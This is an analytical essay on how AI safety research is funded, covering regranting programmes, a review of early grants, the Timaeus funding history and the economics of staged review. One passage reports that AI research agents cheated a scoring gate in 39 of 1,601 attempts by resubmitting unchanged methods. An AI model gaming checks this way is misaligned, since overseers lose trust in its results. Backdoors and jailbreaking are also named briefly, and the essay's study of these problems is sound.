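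These programmes are small. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, listed $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects by July 2026. About $2 million of that was granted in the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, gave $351 million for AI safety in 2025 by one count and about $400 million by another, so Manifund's regrantors gave roughly half a per cent as much in their 2025 cycle.

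### Speculation grants, closed schemes and open ones

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives volunteers budgets for fast "speculation grants" outside its main rounds. Decisions can come within a week. According to the fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, evaluators in the main process later judge what those grants achieved, and each volunteer's budget grows or shrinks accordingly. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the fund's description, puts the program at about 40 volunteers and a combined budget of around $20 million, up from $4 million at first. Applicants also need a speculation grant to be sure of consideration for the larger grants in a main round.

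Adjustable budgets reward volunteers for spotting good projects early. But the main round's evaluators decide what counts as good, so a volunteer can also do well by guessing what they will like. A reader of Manifund's blog proposed a version with the same weakness, in which a large funder that backs a project would repay whoever backed it first. Early funders would no longer have a reason to wait for others to pay. But their safest grants would be to projects the large funder was going to like anyway, which would discourage uncorrelated bets.

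The FTX Future Fund gave many people regranting budgets in 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Lightspeed Grants promised replies within 60 days and let some evaluators fund urgent applications immediately. Those evaluators' budgets changed according to how the grants turned out. Lightspeed Grants appears to have run only one round, in 2023.

Speculation grants were still open in 2026, and Manifund was raising money for another year of regranting. The LTFF was taking applications but going through a transition that could delay payments. Oliver Habryka, a long-serving LTFF manager, had launched Lightcone Commons, which plans four rounds a year using SFF's evaluation method.

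### When one enthusiast is enough

LTFF managers lean towards funding a project if one of them is very excited about it and the others are neutral. Zhang and colleagues explain that a project that excites one person is more likely to be a hit than one that everyone supports but nobody is thrilled about. In one case, a $99,330 grant for websites and other shared infrastructure passed the vote with one manager's strong support, although two colleagues who had examined it closely thought it fell short of the bar for funding.

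In 2023 Habryka also recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher whose broad approach he had often thought fruitless, because Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka expected. Habryka thought it more important to encourage work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he was already sure of. Such grants are a good way for a committee to keep learning from people who disagree with it, but they depend on a manager who will admit to being wrong.

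Letting each regrantor decide alone makes good but odd projects more likely to be funded, but it does the same for harmful ones. Suppose each of 13 regrantors judges independently and has a 20% chance of seeing the worth of a good but odd project. The chance that at least one of them funds it is about 95%, while a committee of five equally perceptive people that needs a majority would fund it only 6% of the time. If a project is harmful and each person has a 5% chance of missing the danger, at least one of the 13 will fund it 49% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the committee. Manifund's screening is therefore an important safeguard, especially for research that could make AI systems more capable.

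Regrantors watch one another's grants. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic backed the research group Timaeus in 2023, two other regrantors added money partly because he had. Hubinger had mentored its founder and knew things about him that other funders didn't. Regranting should make use of such knowledge, but regrantors who share a source of information provide less diversity than the same number of independent regrantors would.

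About three-quarters of the 146 grants regrantors made in the 2025 cycle were for $10,000 or less, but more than half the money went to eight projects. Four of these were organisations with established public records (Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure, Apart Research and AI Digest), which together received about $712,000, more than a third of the total. Yet Manifund had told regrantors that good grants were often small, quick and made within their own networks.

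Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong. He noted that he had wanted to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. Some of these organisations struggled to get money elsewhere, so the grants may have been excellent. But the grants suggest that removing the committee doesn't by itself direct most of the money towards untested ideas.

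### A review of 23 early grants

In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to find out what had become of the LTFF's grantees from November 2018 and April 2019, who had had at least two years to produce something. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* describes his deliberately quick method. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, mostly without contacting them, and judged each result against what he thought one could have expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

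| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% |
| Met expectations | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% |
| Failed | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% |
| All grants reviewed | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% |

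Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40% without explaining the range, but 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations, and only 26% exceeded them. He may have been thinking of the 11 grants' share of the money, which was 41%, or their share of all 28 grants, including the five he skipped, which was 39%.

The six grants with very little information affect the success rate more than this discrepancy does. The share of grants that met expectations is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. These grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others. Finding nothing in a quick search doesn't show that a project failed. Sempere first suspected that grantees who left no trace online had achieved nothing, but when he followed up on some cases, he found that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

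Meeting expectations is also a strange standard for hits-based giving, because a funder who expects little of most grants could be right about nearly all of them and still never find a hit. The video maker Robert Miles received $39,000, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the viewers had become researchers or donors. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow counted as meeting expectations because the centre had survived, although the case for its impact had barely changed.

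Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. One possible lesson is that people should try an idea unpaid and apply once they have something to show. This would improve a fund's success rate, but it would exclude people who can't afford to do the exploratory work without pay.

### Timaeus, from a six-month test to a merger

Petra's growth rings closely resemble an idea from real research. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues, who soon founded Timaeus, proposed to study developmental interpretability. They suspected that much of a neural network's structure forms in phase transitions, which are abrupt changes during training. They planned to look for these changes with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and hoped this would eventually lead to better tools for understanding large models.

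Four Manifund regrantors gave the applicants $143,200 that summer to find out within six months whether the agenda was viable. Jesse Richardson of Manifund confirms in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025) that success meant answering this question, not producing landmark results. The grant therefore paid for information, as Petra's £40,000 would. But the applicants said they expected enough evidence to confirm the agenda's viability, and they listed analyses to complete without naming a result that would count against it.

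Timaeus found transitions in two small networks, including a language model with 3 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The transitions fitted the theory, but they weren't always fast in terms of training steps, so the team began to call them "developmental stages". This could be an honest refinement, since the theory doesn't require transitions to be fast. A sceptic could equally say that the agenda passed its test partly because the team broadened what it was looking for. Both readings are possible because nobody had set a criterion beforehand.

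The team called the project a major success and said its next priority was connecting its work directly to alignment. In 2024 it asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four projects on safety problems, such as detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). The team made its detailed case for safety only when it asked for this larger sum, so the process resembled staged review, although nobody had designed it that way.

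The Timaeus team received $80,680, about 12% of what they had asked for. On the project page, Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, praised the team's execution. He added that he hadn't examined the research in depth and was somewhat sceptical of this kind of theory.

The final report came in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. Hoogland (2026) explains that the team didn't attempt all four projects, partly because of the shortfall and partly because its priorities changed. It never built the backdoor detector, although somebody else succeeded with a closely related method. It also skipped the project on many-shot jailbreaking, a way of getting round a model's safety training with a very long prompt. The team didn't publish its work on a new kind of safety test under the original name, but some of the ideas went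 into a later paper funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fourth project led to a position paper and continuing research. Judged by its original plan, the grant was a partial failure.

Larger funders had meanwhile taken over. SFF gave Timaeus $455,000 in late 2023, and the LTFF was among the funders that contributed later. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, totaling $1,557,000. Manifund puts the 2025 total from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, at about $3.5 million. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging with researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team to form Resolution. Coefficient Giving approved up to $160 million for the new organization, part of it conditional on hiring and computing needs.

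### Was it a 53-fold return?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as though it had been a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 from SFF and Manifund's donors and regrantors. Resolution received $160 million in 2026, and Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is a 53-fold return on the 2023 funding. On that basis, the regrantors' $143,200 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting programme had spent.

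The calculation relies on an imaginary sale of shares in Timaeus. A company that sells a fraction s of itself for R is worth R/s, so investors in 2023 would have valued Timaeus at $599,700/s and investors in 2026 at $32 million/s. Manifund assumes that s is the same each year, so it cancels out when one valuation is divided by the other.

But selling new shares each year dilutes the old ones. Manifund reports that Timaeus raised money in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If it had sold a fraction s of its equity each time, the first investors would keep (1 − s)³ of their original stake. At s = 20%, which is fairly ordinary for a start-up, the return falls from 53-fold to 27-fold and the regrantors' stake is worth $3.9 million. If s is more than about 12%, the stake is worth less than the programme's $5.2 million budget.

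The other inputs matter just as much, as the table shows when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets a tenth of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Only the unconditional $108 million counts | 36-fold | $5.16 million |
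| Timaeus sells 20% of itself each year | 27-fold | $3.9 million |
| An 80% chance that other money would have come | 11-fold | $1.5 million |

Manifund reasonably calls its 20% share conservative. Four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus. The other three came from the AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who may have been the main attraction for a funder.

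The 80% in the last row is an illustration, but Richardson thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have got its other funding anyway. When the team applied to Manifund, it had already made similar requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and SFF paid within months. The grant's clearest effect was to let the team start months sooner, as Hoogland confirms. He is also fairly sure that the regrantors' public support helped it raise money later. Saving time can be valuable if little time is left, but the 53-fold figure doesn't measure that value.

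A more basic objection is that later funding is a cost. A start-up's valuation reflects what investors expect to get back, and they lose money if they are wrong. Coefficient Giving's grant reflects what its staff hope Resolution will achieve, and if they are wrong, the money will have brought the alignment problem no closer to a solution. By this measure, if Timaeus had made the same discoveries with a tenth of the later funding, its return would be a tenth as large. The grant is useful evidence about the regrantors' judgement, because experienced grantmakers found the team promising after three years of work, but it doesn't measure how much the work reduced risk.

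Manifund also chose this example after seeing how it turned out. Its staff asked Anthropic's AI system Claude to rank past grants in retrospect and presented six from near the top. Manifund (2026) argues that a few successes can prove the programme's worth because giving is hits-based. This would hold if one success had clearly produced more good than the whole programme cost, but here it depends on the 53-fold figure, which falls below the necessary level under several plausible assumptions. Funding in the field was also growing quickly, so one of the 201 projects was likely to end up with a very large grant even if the regrantors had chosen no better than other funders.

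### What happened to other grantees

Several other recipients did well. Joseph Bloom had been working independently for six months when regrantors gave him $25,000 for another six. He released a widely used software library for interpretability and later joined the AI Security Institute, where he leads work on model transparency. Rob Long received $7,200 to spend five weeks on AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and done welfare evaluations of one of Anthropic's models. That $2 million is about 278 times Long's grant, a high ratio mainly because the grant covered only five weeks of one person's time.

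The value of the LTFF's examples is more disputed. Logan Smith received $40,000 to build language model tools for alignment researchers, but the results that Zhang and colleagues report concern sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. Zhang believes Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. He considered their work and Anthropic's among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft objected that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because only it gave others enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but said he lacked the expertise to settle it.

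Some grants also disappointed in smaller ways. Regrantors gave $9,000 towards a 2024 survey of AI safety research, and other donors added more. The published survey got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's, and the polished version planned for policymakers never appeared. Nanda, who had funded it, was less convinced than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. Miles released no new videos in the year before the LTFF's 2024 report until shortly before the report was published, though the fund's managers remained happy with his work overall.

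A small grant can also produce a useful negative result. Joshua Clymer spent $1,500 from the LTFF on computing for his first technical safety project. He and his colleagues found that reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, don't reliably learn to judge whether an answer follows instructions. This counted against the hope that training on easy tasks would carry over to hard ones.

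None of this shows what usually happens to grantees. Those who go on to good jobs are easy to find and pleasant to write about, while someone who spent six months on a failed idea and returned to software engineering may leave no public record. Neither funder appears to publish what share of its individual grantees still work on AI safety two or three years later. The LTFF said in 2023 that it was evaluating its training grants with outside help, but no results seem to have appeared.

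### What a fair evaluation would need

An evaluator would have to select every grant from a fixed period, including private ones, before looking at any results. Sempere's sample of 23 grants is too small to show whether hits-based giving works, because if 3% of grants become hits, there is an even chance that 23 grants will contain none. At that rate, the LTFF's 327 grants should contain about ten hits.

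The evaluator would also need to ask grantees and people in their field what happened, since public records are misleading. The fairest way to judge an exploratory grant is by whether its test produced a trustworthy result, even a negative one. Specialists could judge the work without knowing who funded it, and separately record whether the grantee stayed in the field.

Comparing grantees with people the fund refused is harder, because the managers presumably chose the more promising applicants. The LTFF raised its bar at the end of 2022 because it had less money, and its managers estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have cleared the new bar. Some applicants therefore got money in early 2022, while others with similar ratings were refused later mainly because of when they applied. An evaluator could get around the selection problem by following both groups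 for several years and comparing their output and jobs. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because hiring in AI safety also changed over that period and managers may have become stricter in their ratings. One per cent of what the fund paid out in those 16 months would be about $120,000, which is probably enough to employ an evaluator for a year.

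## Why decide in stages

If Timaeus's six-month test had gone badly, Coefficient Giving could have turned the team down later without losing anything. Option value is economists' term for the worth of being able to stop or continue later. A first stage, however cheap, has option value only if the funder could learn something from it that would change the decision.

### Starting a project that looks like a loss

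Suppose a project has two stages, the first costing 1 and the second 9. It has a 10% chance of returning 80 and otherwise returns nothing. A funder who commits to both stages at the start pays 10 for an average return of 8, an expected loss of 2.

Now suppose the first stage shows reliably whether the project will succeed. The funder pays 1 every time but pays the other 9 only when the project is going to work, which makes it worth

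−1 + 0.1 × (80 − 9) = 6.1.

The research and its chances are the same as before. The gain of 8.1 comes entirely from not spending 9 on the second stage in the 90% of cases where it would fail.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a rule for projects with many stages. Their funder pays costs along the way, collects the benefit only at the end and can stop at any point. At each step the funder knows the expected cost of finishing (C), the average benefit to expect from finishing (μ), and how uncertain that benefit still is (its standard deviation, σ). Money already spent plays no part. If the possible benefits follow a bell curve, and the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, the funder should continue as long as

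C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ].

Here Y follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of the values of Y that are at least μ.

If σ equals C, an expected benefit of about 30% of the remaining cost is enough to justify continuing. If σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the funder should sometimes continue even when the expected benefit is negative, because a funder who can stop never has to accept a negative benefit. Roberts and Weitzman give the example of an oil field where a well would lose money on average. A cheap seismographic test can still be worthwhile, since the company will build the rig only if the results are encouraging.

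In *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin applied the rule to a US plan to make liquid fuel from coal, using 1980 data. Cost estimates ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. In their base case, a $10 billion development programme was worth continuing even if the fuel looked likely to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. They thought the government should have asked whether the fuel looked promising enough to investigate further, rather than whether to launch a crash programme. They also suspected that three or four stopping points would work about as well as continuous review, so an alignment funder probably wouldn't gain much by reviewing a two-year project every month.

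The formula fits gradual development better than discovery because it assumes that each piece of news changes the funder's estimate only slightly. Roberts and Weitzman exclude sudden breakthroughs, but the simpler two-stage example doesn't require this.

### When a gate does harm

Reviewers make mistakes at real gates. If a fraction g of good projects and a fraction b of bad ones pass, and success is worth V, the two-stage project is worth

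−1 + 0.1g(V − 9) − 0.9b × 9.

| How the funder decides | Success is worth 80 | Success is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to both stages | −2 | 10 |
| Perfect gate | 6.1 | 18.1 |
| Gate passes 80% of good and 20% of bad projects | 3.06 | 12.66 |
| Gate passes 50% of good and 20% of bad projects | 0.93 | 6.93 |

Even the gate that misses half the good projects turns an expected loss into a small gain when success is worth 80, but it cuts the project's value from 10 to 6.93 when success is worth 200. It saves the same amount on bad projects either way, but missing a good project loses 191 at the higher value instead of 71. This gate becomes harmful once success is worth more than about 139, while the one that passes 80% of good projects remains useful until success is worth 333.

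The harm comes from treating the gate's result as binding. A project that fails the weaker gate still has about a 6.5% chance of success. If success is worth 200, that chance is worth 13, and the second stage costs only 9, so the funder should continue anyway. A funder who weighed the result correctly would lose nothing from the review except its cost. But grant officers have the same reasons for caution here as with exploratory grants, so they probably treat most gates as more binding than they should.

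Rarity alone makes little difference. With a 1% chance of a payoff of 2,000, committing to both stages is again worth 10, and the weaker gate cuts this to 7.17. But reviewers who rarely see a success have little chance to learn what one looks like early on, so they are likely to miss more of them. Hits-based funders therefore have good reason to treat a failed review as advice, especially when the next stage costs little compared with the value of success.

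A review also takes time. When success is worth 200, the better gate improves on committing to both stages by 2.66, but a delay that destroys a sixth of the payoff cancels that advantage. If each year brings a 90% chance of another year in which to use the result, as in one of the earlier exploration cases, this takes a delay of about 21 months. If the chance is 50%, it takes about three months. A funder with short timelines should decide within weeks or keep paying the team during the review.

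Preparing the case for expansion also costs something, even for projects that don't pass the gate. If it costs 0.2, the better gate's value at a payoff of 80 falls from 3.06 to 2.86. A larger danger is that researchers will choose first-stage work because it will look good in their case for expansion. If this raises the share of bad projects that pass from 20% to 40%, the value falls from 3.06 to 1.44, and at about 58% the project isn't worth starting. Agreeing on the test in advance limits this danger, and so would asking Petra for only the result and a page of explanation.

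### Which idea to test first

A funder with several ideas has to decide what order to explore them in and when to stop. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a row of closed boxes, each with an unknown reward, a cost to open and a wait before the contents are known. The searcher can stop at any time but keeps only the best reward found.

His solution gives each box a reservation price, which is the certain reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. The searcher should open boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop when the best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box. If a box costs c to open and holds a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and the reward arrives immediately, its reservation price is R − c/p.

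The rule can favour an option that looks worse on almost every count. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way of making a product and can investigate two technologies:

- Alpha costs 15 to investigate and takes one period. It will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability.
- Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing.

With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The company should still start with omega, because its reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. If omega works, the company never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, only slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha, but the reasoning is general. The order doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, because the searcher can fall back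 on something else.

Weitzman noted that a deadline can reverse the order, since a company with time for only one investigation should choose alpha. His searcher also keeps only one reward, whereas an alignment funder can use a lie detector and a better training method together, and so has less reason to begin with the long shot. He assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) found that reservation prices still give the best strategy for many kinds of learning during the search. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) let the searcher take a box without opening it, which is like funding a project without a gate. This option can change both the best order and the best stopping point.

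### Which task to do first

The same logic applies within a project. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) argues that people waste time by starting with the easy parts, only to discover that the hard part is impossible and have to throw everything away. He recommends starting with the tasks that reveal the most, per unit of time, about whether the project will fail.

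Suppose Petra's project has two tasks, both must succeed, and she stops if the first one fails. Collecting the training history of a large model takes 12 weeks and has a 90% chance of working. Looking for marks in a small network takes two weeks and has a 20% chance of finding any. She can expect to spend 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 weeks if she starts with the large model, and 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4 weeks if she starts with the small network. The chance that both tasks succeed is 18% either way.

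When tasks reveal failure only at the end, it is best to rank them by chance of failure divided by length and start with the highest. Here that ratio is 40% per week for the small network and less than 1% per week for the large model. For failures that can appear at any moment, Steinhardt ranks tasks by ln(1/p)/t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time required. The two methods can give different orders when tasks are close. For a half-hour task with a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task with a 40% chance, the first method puts the short task first, while the second puts the long one first by a narrow margin. Since both probabilities are guesses, a researcher shouldn't spend long on such cases.

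Steinhardt would go further and look for a quick test of every task before finishing any of them. One of his methods is to replace a difficult component with a stand-in that is given the right answers. Petra could give auditors invented marks that identify hidden goals perfectly, and see whether the auditors do anything differently. If they don't, real marks won't help them either, and she will have learned this without studying any networks.

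He also warns against reading too much into one failed experiment, which may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. If reviewers at a gate reject an idea whenever an experiment fails, they will miss many good projects. They should ask why the experiment failed, and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. Steinhardt's evidence that his approach works comes mostly from his own career. He made little progress for over a year, then finished about one project every four months, though he says other changes contributed.

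A grant whose renewal depends on positive results works against this ordering, because a finished dataset looks like progress and an early failure doesn't.

### What cheaper first experiments do

Cloud computing offers evidence of what happens when the first stage suddenly costs less. Before 2006, a web start-up had to buy servers before it knew whether it would have customers. Then Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts, so founders could test an idea before buying hardware. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) compared industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with others, such as drugs and semiconductors. Their sample covered 8,961 companies that received their first venture funding between 2002 and 2010.

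First funding rounds in the affected industries became about 20% smaller on average, relative to those in other industries. The number of companies receiving first funding rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, while elsewhere it rose from about 350 to 450. Investors were less likely to take a board seat and more likely to give up after one round. But when companies did get a second round, their valuations rose 15% to 20% more between rounds than those of comparable companies. This suggests investors were backing longer shots, not simply worse companies.

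In the two-stage example, with a perfect gate and a payoff of 80, the project is worth starting if its chance of success is above 1/71, or about 1.4%. If the first stage costs 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.14%.

AI agents may now be making some alignment experiments cheaper by a much larger factor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods, and trying each one on a small model for about half an hour. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 and produce about 150 scored methods, or roughly $6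 per method excluding computing hardware. A human researcher, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, could cost $1,200 for eight hours spent developing one idea.

The work was itself done in stages. After the cheap trials, Chen and colleagues ran the leading methods on a test that the agents had never seen, then tried the best of them on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the unseen test, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems where those researchers had proposed any. This comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. The agents' score is also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, which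 inflates it.

So the first experiment has become far cheaper for problems like these, but the agents mostly repeated the dominant approach in the literature, while the venture investors had tried longer shots. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. Chen and colleagues then ran agents that had to propose something more novel. The winning method did much better in the simulated conversations on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A funder who wants agents to make uncorrelated bets will have to ask for them.

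Cheaper experiments also make the quality of the gate more important. In the two-stage example, cutting the cost of the first stage from 1 to 0.1 adds 0.9 to the project's value, but the gain disappears if the share of bad projects that pass rises from 20% to 31%. The gate also lets through more bad projects for each good one when success is less likely. If it passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, that ratio is about two to one when projects have a 10% chance of success and about 25 to one when they have a 1% chance.

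Chen and colleagues found agents cheating to get past the gate in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts, but the same model powered the agents and confirmed the cheating, and it may have missed some cases.

Honest mistakes could be harder to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that much alignment research involves judgements that people can't easily check, so AI agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice. Running more cheap experiments wouldn't help, because all of them could contain the same error.

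Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training. They also expect some harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on a task for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Agents might draw attention away from these failures, as cheap first bets drew it away from complex technologies. But agents might also free people to work on these failures, since Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report having far too few researchers to pursue all their exciting directions.

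Petra's idea falls somewhere in between. Agents could search hundreds of small networks for growth rings at little cost, but there is no benchmark for recognising one, so she would still have to examine the patterns they found.

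## Staged review in industry, government and venture funding

For decades, companies that develop new products have had to decide whether to expand a project, and many now use a procedure that the management scholar Robert Cooper named stage-gate. His *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes a series of stages, typically five, with a gate before each one.

Before a gate meeting, the project leader sends the gatekeepers a short account of what the team learned in the last stage and a plan for the next. *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System* describes the gatekeepers as the senior managers who control the people and money the next stage needs, so their approval also commits those resources. Stage-Gate, the firm that promotes the method, lists six criteria: fit with the company's strategy, advantage over competing products, the market's attractiveness, technical feasibility, use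 of the company's existing strengths, and financial reward compared with risk. Some companies turn a few of these into knock-out questions and score the rest. The meeting ends with a decision to continue, stop or pause the project, or to send the team back to redo part of the work.

A company's version of an impact story is the business case, which becomes more demanding from gate to gate.

| Gate | What the managers decide | The business case they expect |
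|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to look into the idea | A few yes-or-no questions, without financial analysis |
| 2 | Whether to study it in detail | A rough estimate of sales and costs |
| 3 | Whether to develop the product | A full case, with a product definition, market study and forecast |
| 4 | Whether to test it with customers | The same case, updated with development results |
| 5 | Whether to launch | Test results and final forecasts |

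The requirements rise most at the third gate, just before spending rises sharply. Petra would pass the first gate if her idea was relevant and feasible, and would need to make the full case only when she asked for £600,000. Later gates rely more on measurements. In a survey of 166 managers at Dutch and British companies, cited in the University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 5*, the criteria companies used most when deciding whether to begin customer trials were product performance and quality, each used by roughly two-thirds or more.

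The firm Stage-Gate compares its process to poker, because the quality of information improves as the bets get larger. This holds only if each stage tests something that could end the project. The firm's claims of better returns are not independent evidence. A company can eventually check its gatekeepers' judgement against the sales of the products it launched, but an alignment funder may never get an equally clear answer.

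### Changing a project instead of ending it

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), modelled on the military research agency DARPA, has funded risky energy technology since 2009. ARPA-E makes most of the case for impact before any team applies. According to the think tank ITIF (2021), each programme must explain how success would change the global energy landscape, identify the main barriers, and set milestones and measures of progress. One early programme aimed to develop batteries for electric vehicles at $250 per kilowatt-hour, when they typically cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants had to explain how their battery could reach that price, but the programme director had already argued that cheap batteries would matter.

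After ARPA-E selects a team, the team and the programme director negotiate technical milestones. They meet at least quarterly, and the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed critical ones and may not recover. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* reports how the ratings changed from one quarter to the next in the agency's first six years.

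| Rating | Share of all quarters | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 38% | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 55% | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A project rated red had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter. A funder that stopped every project at its first red rating would have stopped many whose ratings later improved. Some ratings may have improved because the director changed the milestones, and the data can't distinguish these cases from technical progress.

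ARPA-E ended only 25 projects early. The National Academies give the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the share was either 6% or 11%. Since 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, the agency ended at most roughly one in four of those.

Projects were changed much more often than they were ended. At least 45% gained or lost a milestone, and the share that changed in some way is probably higher, because changes to a milestone's target or date were often not recorded in the database. When a team missed a milestone, the director tried to find out why, and might lower the target, postpone the milestone or drop it. On average, projects received $0.2 million on top of an initial $2.3 million, and another six months.

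*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) treated these decisions as options to abandon, shrink or expand a project. Goldstein and Kearney found that staff changed timelines especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timeline had been cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than others that ended up a similar size. This suggests that directors could recognise weak projects while they were under way, although the cuts may also have reduced output.

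Reviewers' initial scores were a poorer guide to results. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 165 completed projects and found that 55% had average review scores too low to win funding by rank alone. Directors chose them anyway, often because at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. These projects did about as well as the rest on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment.

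The comparison is imprecise. For publications, the low-scoring projects' success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 percentage points lower than the others' to 9 points higher. Projects with one especially low score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, but this was the only one of 15 comparisons to reach the usual 5% level of significance, so it could be due to chance. The comparison also excludes rejected proposals, because nobody could observe how they would have turned out. Still, if scores are this weak at predicting which funded projects will do well, a funder would probably gain more from a good review after six months than from a stricter one at the start.

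### A small award, then a larger one

The Department of Energy also funds small companies in two phases under the Small Business Innovation Research programme. The first award was $150,000 in recent years, and winners can then compete for a second of about $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and the budget determines how many receive awards. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be similar, except that only those above it received awards.

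Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used this cut-off to estimate the awards' effects. The applications dated from 1995 to 2013 and covered renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil fuels (Howell 2019, a report for the department). The first award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014). At that rate, it takes about 11 awards of $150,000, or $1.7 million, for one more company to raise venture capital. The award also increased patenting and revenue, and its effects were stronger for companies that were short of money.

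The second award had no measurable effect except a small one on patents weighted by citations. Howell's summary in the NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* partly explains this. Almost 40% of first-phase winners didn't apply for the second phase, and those who did tended to have weaker prospects. A company that has found a private investor has less reason to spend weeks on a government application. Even reviewers who judged well therefore had a weaker pool to choose from in the second phase.

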